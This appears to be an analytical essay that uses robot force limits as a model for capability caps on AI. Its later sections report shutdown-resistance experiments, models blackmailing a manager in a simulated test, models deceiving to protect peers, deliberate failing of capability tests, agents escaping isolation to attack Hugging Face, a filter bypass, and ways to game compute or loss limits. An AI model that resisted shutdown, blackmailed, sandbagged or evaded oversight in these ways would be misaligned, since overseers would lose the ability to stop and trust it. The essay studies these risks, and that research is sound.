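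An accident at a chess tournament in Moscow, where a robot arm broke a seven-year-old player's finger, shows how a badly planned application can injure someone. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, it was a Universal Robots arm, and the supplier, Tech Con, said it had power and force limiting (PFL) and should have stopped on contact. They report that the arm had a rigid gripper and no sensors to detect people, and that whoever set it up had not assessed the risks properly or allowed for how children behave. The limits in ISO's table wouldn't have shown whether the arm was safe for a child either, because the pain thresholds came only from adult volunteers.

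### What accident records can and cannot tell us

To find out whether force limits reduce injuries, we would compare how many people force-limited and conventional robots injure per hour that people spend near them. The American and Korean studies below don't separate the two types of robot or count those hours, so we can't use them to calculate the injury rate for either type.

Fatal robot accidents are the best documented. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths in the federal census of fatal work injuries. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and suspects that the search missed some cases. Most of the machines appeared to be traditional industrial robots. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam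 or looking for a fault.

Those 24 deaths point to a weakness of fences, since people have to go inside them to repair the machine. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, assuming the number of robots in American factories also grew. But better fences, or better habits of cutting the power before a repair, could have produced the same trend.

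*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examines nonfatal injuries using reports of severe accidents to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The reports include 77 accidents involving robots from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. Hamrikova and colleagues list several causes from these reports, including guards that were easy to bypass and maintenance with the power still on. A force limit could have prevented some of these injuries, but the totals don't show how many of the robot arms already had one.

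In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found mostly milder injuries. Of 1,076 insurance claims involving robots, 85% led to no more than a week off work. Their summary classifies 75.7% of the claims as involving robotic arms for collaborative applications, but this figure is very weak evidence about force-limited robots. The reviewers classified the claims from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted uses such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative, so an ordinary industrial arm could qualify. Most of the period also came before ISO published its force and pressure limits in 2016.

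About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and limiting the robot's force doesn't prevent those injuries. Claims fell by about half over the two decades. Safer machines may be part of the reason, but employers leaving the state scheme to insure themselves or a general decline in claims may also have contributed.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, nearly all of them in manufacturing, but a count alone doesn't show how risky the robots were. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the US workplace safety research institute NIOSH, calls for a standard way to classify robot injuries. Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots.

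Better records might not show fewer injuries overall, because a force-limited robot may bump into people every week, while a fenced one seldom touches anybody. Force limits probably make accidents less severe, but a simple count could hide that or even make the safer robot look worse. There is good evidence that a blunt, slow, light arm does little harm when it hits someone who can move away. This is a narrower claim than saying that force limits made robots safe to work beside. Such arms have plausibly prevented injuries in factories, but the accident studies can't confirm it.

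### Is the standard too strict or too lax?

The 2006 version of ISO 10218 required a robot near people to meet at least one of three limits: a speed of 0.25 m/s, a power of 80 watts or a static force of 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues argued that these limits were more than ten times stricter than necessary and slowed robots down.

Their own figures support a margin of roughly that size for the forehead, but not for the rest of the face. The force that breaks an upper jaw is only about four times the old limit, and a heavy robot can break facial bones at two to four times the old speed. They also judged the limits by whether bones broke, whereas ISO later based its pressure limits on the onset of pain. Whether a limit is too strict depends on whether it is supposed to prevent fractures or pain. They acknowledge that the low speed was also meant to give people time to get out of the way.

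They recommended replacing the blanket limits with more specific ones, and in 2016 ISO published separate limits for each region of the body. Complaints then shifted to the formula that converts those limits into speeds. In the collision tests described in the previous section, Schneider and colleagues found the formula too cautious for a rounded elbow cap and nearly nine times too permissive for a hard edge.

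Zanella and colleagues point out a different flaw. For clamping, ISO lowers the permitted force, but its model still treats the body part as free to recoil. They recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy. For the chest this changes little, because 40 kg is already a lot to push. A forearm, however, has an effective mass of only 2 kg in ISO's table. Take the robot with an effective mass of 15 kg from the previous section and suppose that it pins a forearm against a bench. For the same force limit, the ratio of the two permitted speeds is

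$$\frac{v_{\text{free}}}{v_{\text{trapped}}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_R+m_H}{m_H}}=\sqrt{\frac{15+2}{2}}\approx 2.9.$$

An engineer who lowers the force limit for clamping but still uses a formula that assumes the forearm can recoil will let the robot move almost three times too fast.

Other researchers are trying to show where robots could safely move faster. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports experiments in which researchers struck pig feet, as substitutes for human hands, with objects of various shapes and masses at various speeds. They want data on injuries to hands that are free to move, so that engineers don't have to be overly cautious about such collisions.

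The best defense of ISO is that nobody should rely on the formula alone. The German accident insurers ask engineers to measure force and pressure on the finished installation, which should reveal a hard edge or a trapped forearm whatever the formula predicts. This is a good defense where someone takes the measurements. ISO's 2025 revision keeps the 2016 specification's basic approach, so the accuracy of the limits still depends heavily on that final check.

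### Six conditions for a force limit to work

Force limits work as well as they do because robot arms and human bodies have some convenient properties. Each condition below is paired with a question about AI.

1. The harm passes through one physical channel. An arm can bruise or crush someone only by pressing on them, directly or with whatever it holds, so a limit at the point of contact covers every such injury. This is less true of robots that run on modern AI models. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, list harms that involve no force at all, such as recording people in their homes, misinforming them and displacing their jobs. Is there any single point that all the serious harms from an AI system have to pass through?

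2. People can measure the quantity. A force gauge gives a reading in newtons before anybody gets hurt, and newtons mean the same thing in every factory. Can anyone measure an AI system's capability in advance, in a unit that tracks the harm it could do?

3. Human tolerance is known and stable. Estimates of how much force a chest can take still differ by a factor of two or so, and children need limits of their own. But bodies don't become more fragile from one year to the next. Do we know how much AI capability society can tolerate, and will that amount stay the same?

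4. The limit holds whatever the controller does. A Class I arm meets this condition because it has no more strength to use. A strong arm with a software cap meets it only while the safety system works and nobody changes the settings. Would a limit on an AI system hold if the system, or its user, were trying to get around it?

5. Useful work is possible below the limit. A weak arm can pack boxes, but it can't replace the die-casting and forklift robots in Layne's fatality records. Can an AI system do what people want from it without the capability that makes it dangerous?

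6. Someone enforces the limit. In Moscow the arm reportedly had force limiting, but nobody had made sure that the whole setup was safe for a child. Who would check that an AI developer had stayed within a limit, and what would happen to one that had not?

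## Why might AI need limits as well as oversight and shutdown?

Whether AI can meet these six conditions matters only if it needs a limit. Developers would have little reason to make an AI system weaker if they could reliably give it good goals or halt it when it went wrong. The case for limits therefore begins with doubts that they can do either.

### Bounding abilities and shaping goals

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the ways of controlling an AI that far surpasses people into two groups. *Capability control* restricts what the system can do, while *motivation selection* shapes its goals. Bostrom's forms of capability control are boxing (cutting the system off from the outside world), incentives (giving it reasons to cooperate), stunting (limiting its intelligence or the information it receives) and tripwires (shutting it down automatically when a test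 shows signs of danger). Stunting comes closest to a capability limit. Boxing limits access, and a tripwire is oversight that ends in shutdown.

Bostrom considered capability control a stopgap, because people who build a powerful system will eventually want to use its power, and then its goals have to be right. That is a good reason not to rely on limits forever, but a weaker reason not to use them now, while nobody can reliably check a model's goals.

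### Why almost any goal favors staying on

A robot arm works the same way whether or not someone is about to press its stop button. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, may not, because it can't finish a task while it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it will work out that it will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes part of fetching the coffee. The machine doesn't have to fear death to reason this way, and the same reasoning applies to other objectives, such as curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

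Several researchers have proved theorems that support this intuition. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, if shutdown is final, avoiding it is the better policy on average for most goals an agent could have, because being off rules out every other outcome. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will always act to prevent the press.

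One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that some natural replies reject this assumption, and gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat the thing, but it also wants to obey. Developers could try to train the same preference into an agent by penalizing disobedience. However, Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary penalty can absolutely forbid disobedience. A large enough reward for the task outweighs any finite penalty, so the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

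Thorstad also thinks the coffee argument skips a step. Staying on may help an agent achieve one goal, but the agent may have other goals, including respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. This is a fair objection to the claim that any capable agent will resist shutdown, but it leaves open which agents will.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a more precise answer in 2017 with a game between an AI agent and a person who holds its off switch. The agent's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering would benefit them. It can disable the switch and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

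Suppose the action is worth 10 points to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the agent can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The agent does better by leaving the switch alone, because the person may know something that it doesn't.

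But people make mistakes. Let $p$ be the agent's confidence that the action is good (at least one half) and $e$ the chance that the person decides wrongly, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Then

$$V_{\text{act}} = 10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1), \qquad V_{\text{wait}} = 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e),$$

and waiting is better exactly when $e < 1-p$. In words, the agent should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent thinks it is itself.

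| Agent's confidence | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

An agent that is certain of its objective gains by disabling its off switch unless the person is perfectly rational. Zhang and colleagues take the rationality condition from the original game. Russell's remedy is to keep the agent uncertain about what people want.

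That remedy may become harder to apply as systems improve. A more capable agent will often have more reason for confidence, and people will find its proposals harder to judge, so $1-p$ falls while $e$ rises. If the agent's confidence is justified, the person in the game benefits when it ignores the switch. The danger is an overconfident agent. If it is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time, acting earns an average of 2 points, when waiting would have earned 5. The game also assumes that the agent cares about the person's interests, which training may not achieve.

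### What models do when people try to stop them

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 did so 88% to 95% of the time. Perez reports rates as high as 97% for some models across more than 100,000 trials.

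Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate also fell to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining how to comply.

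Perez draws a gloomier lesson from the same study. Most models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over anything a user types. Both readings have some merit. Clear instructions help a great deal, but few people would have expected an instruction to work less well in the more authoritative place.

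In the best-known experiment, run by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in a simulated company, where emails revealed that a manager was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. According to Perez, five leading models blackmailed the manager in 79% to 96% of runs. Anthropic said that "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options (Fortune, 2025). Zhang and colleagues add that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it took the scenario to be real, but only 6.5% of the time when it wrote that someone was testing it. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for self-preservation as only weakly positive, partly because the harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's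 goal.

Perez contrasts the rates of 79% to 97% in these engineered dilemmas with results from a broader benchmark by Chen and colleagues. In the benchmark's realistic, harmless-looking scenarios, models misbehaved 15.8% of the time when the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest rates for any motive, and 26% of the time when it was minimizing effort. The comparison is a little unfair because the higher range combines blackmail with shutdown sabotage, but it suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on the scenario.

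Two studies from late 2026 cover more ordinary situations. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models by having a simulated person let each model make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or report its own mistake. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure is broad, covering stalling and arguing as well as sabotage. In 43% of the cases, the model appeared to comply in the conversation, but the logs showed that it had never taken the step it had promised or reported.

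Self-preservation was most common, at 69% of episodes, when the decision involved giving up access or computing power. That is worrying for any plan to impose limits later that depends on the system's cooperation.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and looked at how seven models responded. They ran 63,000 tests, and gave each model a way to check that a request really came from its operator. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the kind of work. The team also ran a smaller set of tests without the check, and planted 32 fake stop requests per model in files that the models read. These are the results for command-line tasks:

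| Model | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is therefore caution about who is giving the order, and a model that obeys everyone is also a problem. But caution doesn't explain all of the resistance. In 61% of the failures in the recordings of real developers' sessions, the model had already confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in those recordings, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, which is close to Russell's coffee machine example.

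On this evidence, most current models usually stop when a verified operator tells them to. Thorstad's caution about the math-problem study also applies to the programming tests, because continuing to work would not have caused serious harm in either. These experiments can't show how a much more capable system would behave when more was at stake.

### Oversight has to be faster than the harm

Even a perfectly obedient system has to receive the order in time. If $T_d$ is the time it takes to detect a problem, $T_c$ the time to decide what to do, $T_s$ the time for the stop to take effect and $T_h$ the time until the harm is irreversible, oversight works only if

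$$T_d + T_c + T_s < T_h.$$

A robot with a laser scanner has the same timing problem, because it must stop before a person reaches it. Its engineers can measure the braking time and assume a walking speed, but nobody knows $T_h$ for an AI system in advance.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code, then applied hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries to it. They warn that delays can make otherwise sound interventions useless, and they point to a 30-minute lag in monitoring. During that lag, an agent taking one action every five seconds would take 360 actions, and a thousand such agents would take 360,000. The researchers also found that the public documents name someone with the authority to expand an AI system's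 deployment but nobody with the authority to cut it back, though companies may have such a person without saying so.

Detection can be slow, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an internal test got out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

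Automated monitors are much faster than people. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At five seconds per step, that is about 18 seconds' notice, enough for an automatic cutoff but not for people to discuss what to do. If the monitor is itself an AI model, though, it may not be impartial. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes a study in which models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted deceptively to keep other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to.

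Any plan to shut a system down once it becomes too capable also has a timing problem. Conitzer points out that by the time people notice, the system may already be able to prevent its shutdown, and people may be reluctant to give up the benefits. Conitzer explores giving the system the goal of being shut down, which only a system of worrying ability could achieve. A weaker system would instead pursue its second objective, doing useful work, while a dangerous one would switch itself off. Conitzer doesn't claim that this would certainly work. The system might do damage on the way to shutting itself down, and its developers might respond by making shutdown harder to achieve and trying again.

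### Arguing from inability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants often have to write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI researchers are adapting the idea. One of the newer types of argument, the *inability argument*, is that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing.

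If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it won't do so even if its goals are bad, a terrorist is using it, or monitoring fails. Nobody has to prove anything about its intentions. A weak robot arm gives the same kind of guarantee, because its weakness limits the force of every motion, whatever the cause.

It is harder to get evidence that a model can't cause a particular harm than to get the same evidence for a robot arm. Developers have to work out how the model could cause the harm, find tasks that stand in for the necessary steps, and show that the model fails at those tasks even with good tools, skilled prompting and extra training. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once.

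The tests are also reliable only if the model tries its best. Perez cites research showing that models can deliberately fail capability tests, so the developer still has to consider the model's intentions during testing, but has to rule out only this one kind of bad behavior. The conclusion drawn from the tests can also stop being true. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that its abilities may change with new prompts, tools or fine-tuning.

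Filtering a capable model's outputs doesn't support an argument that the model itself is unable to cause harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Safety depended on the weaker model's inability only for the redirected requests, and on the filters for everything else. Three days after the release, Perez recounts, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the bypass was narrow and that comparable abilities were available elsewhere, and it restored access by July 1 after training a filter to block the bypass.

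An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, is easiest to make for weak models and fails as models improve. Developers then have to rely on oversight and alignment, or use a capability limit to keep the model below the level at which the argument fails.

### Who is asking for limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to set some limits on AI by law. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would take power from the people who built it instead of giving them more. Aguirre would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and manage the powerful general systems that already exist. Governments would enforce this mainly through the specialized chips that AI needs, because chips are scarce and easy to count, unlike software, which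 is easy to copy.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes a more conditional case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He defines *capability restraint* as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. His main argument is that if developers need longer to make the next generation of systems safe than they take to build it, they will fail, even with AI doing most of the safety research. He emphasizes having the option to slow down, or "building the brakes", which could mean a temporary halt and doesn't require a permanent ceiling.

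By October 2026, some people close to the industry wanted to go further. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, said we may need to limit how intelligent future systems become. They gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented Newton from naming them. Newton attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to the companies' progress toward AI that can research and train its own successors. Newton also points out that nobody yet has the means to enforce such a cap and that the US government opposes it.

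In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Unlike the fear of hostile AI, this concern would remain even if alignment were solved. It resembles the rising error rate in the off-switch game, where the agent means well but the person can no longer tell which proposals to block.

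The essay proposes loosening the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, and having developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, but doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the essay, concludes that this amounts to no limits at all. That is a reasonable description of the current proposal, which has no number or enforcer, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that forbids progress until monitoring works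 could hold a company back for years.

### The case against limits

Some critics think better oversight and alignment would make caps unnecessary. Perez, who wants stronger powers to stop AI systems, points out that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Operators can revoke that program's passwords or cut its connection whatever the model produces, so resistance in the model's output does not necessarily prevent them from stopping it. This works best when the system runs in one place, because stopping one part of a system spread over many services may leave the rest running.

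Alignment may also be improving. In the ShutdownMod tests with a signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 0.1% of one set of programming tasks and in none of the others. If developers can give systems good goals, a capability limit mostly prevents benefits, such as new treatments and better defenses against cyberattacks. Such a limit is by definition a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem already carry a high one.

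Limiting an AI's capability makes each failure less harmful, even when better oversight and alignment have made failures rarer. If AI agents ignored 0.1% of requests to stop, a million requests would still produce a thousand failures. A cap isn't worth the lost capability if each failure means that an agent finishes some code nobody wanted, but a thousand failures are far too many if one of them could be an attack on a power grid.

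Carlsmith is sympathetic to restraint, but he also takes seriously the objection that limits could themselves do harm. International limits could concentrate power in whoever runs them, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly designed limit could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an *overhang*, in which progress builds up unused and then reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt. These objections mainly concern how governments might impose limits, and they matter less for a company that restricts its own model.

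Carlsmith replies to outright opponents of restraint that if they admit humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only through restraint, and still reject it, they are planning to die in those scenarios. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the scenarios are. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the experiments on shutdown have yet shown that such a catastrophe is likely.

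## In what unit could a limit on AI capability be set?

A limit on AI capability has to be a number that rival companies would all interpret the same way. Robot designers could state force limits in newtons, but AI researchers have several candidate units, none of them created for setting limits.

Cheating on a force limit is hard because an inspector can press the finished robot arm against a gauge. We can judge each candidate unit for AI by whether outsiders can measure it, whether it tracks harm, and whether a developer could lower the reading without making the model less capable.

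### Training compute

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the candidate that lawmakers already use. It is easy to count. If $N$ chips with a top speed of $s$ operations per second run at a fraction $u$ of that speed for a time $T$, the total is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times T.$$

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second. A cluster of 25,000 of them, running at 40% of that speed, performs $10^{19}$ operations per second and reaches a total of $10^{26}$ operations after 116 days. Outsiders can check such a figure against chip purchases and electricity bills, but they can't check most facts about an AI model this way.

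The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$. In California, developers above that threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

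None of these laws forbids a training run of any size. The nearest equivalent in robotics would be a rule that anyone who builds an arm above a certain weight must assess its risks and report accidents. To turn the threshold into a cap, lawmakers would have to ban runs above it, and the ban would limit capability less each year even if everyone complied.

It would get weaker because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If $g$ is the yearly gain, a run of $C$ operations $t$ years after the cap begins achieves what would have taken

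$$C_{\text{eff}} = C\,g^{\,t}$$

operations at the start. With $g = 6$ and a cap of $10^{26}$:

| Years after the cap begins | What a run at the cap would once have taken | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The estimate is rough, but a smaller gain would only delay the problem. If the gain were threefold a year, a run at the cap would still be equivalent to $9 \times 10^{26}$ operations after two years.

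Lawmakers could lower the cap on a schedule, as in the last column. After about 15 months, the cap would drop below the EU's present threshold. After three years, a thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed could reach the cap in about two weeks, so inspectors would have to watch many more buildings.

Recent models suggest that the erosion is well under way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that this figure includes post-training, and calls it bad news for international agreements that would rely on counting compute.

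California's law also counts that later training, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the state's threshold for a frontier model. The law would still cover Anthropic if even one of its models crossed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Kaplan's wording doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, crossed it.

Using a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, has found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling steeply. If it fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years. A cap on training would not stop this decline, so an ability that only large companies can afford to use one year may be affordable to almost anyone the next.

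Training compute is easy to measure and fairly hard to fake, but its link to harm keeps getting weaker. A developer can stay under a cap without cheating and still get more capability from the same amount of training compute. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer over each question, which uses compute only when the model runs.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

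A limit on the result of training, rather than on what goes into it, would not erode in this way. *Pretraining loss* is one such measure. Before a language model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for every other token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

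$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a limit on one also sets a limit on the other.

OpenAI measures loss on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. These losses mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

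On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing what a model learns by compressing text, which is mathematically the same task as predicting it. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" and stay within the first one until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

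*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a forecast by Pachocki. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be. Pachocki also expects current auditing methods to become less effective as the loss falls to that range, because models will more often detect that they are being tested.

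That admission is the main difficulty with using loss like a force limit. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 raises the typical probability of the right token from 47% to 50%, but we can't tell from that three-point increase whether the model could design a virus. The volunteers in Mainz could signal the force at which pain began, whereas people can only match levels of loss to capabilities after seeing what models at each level can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale.

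Developers may reach the range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out code to test on.

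### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4, published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

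| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

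OpenAI's curve is a longer-term example. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Companies learned to train models to reason during those years, and a limit set on loss would hardly have reflected that change. A robot engineer would make the same mistake by rating an arm on its motor before fitting the gears.

Kaplan also argues that developers could evade a loss limit while giving up almost nothing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, a company could change how it organizes training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as strong. Under a limit, companies would want their models to look worse on tests, which is easier than making them look better, as they normally try to do. For instance, a company could exclude anything resembling the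 test code from its training data and lose little elsewhere. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar objection in reply to Davidmanheim, who answers that most other measures would be easier to game, at least as long as nobody sabotages the score on purpose.

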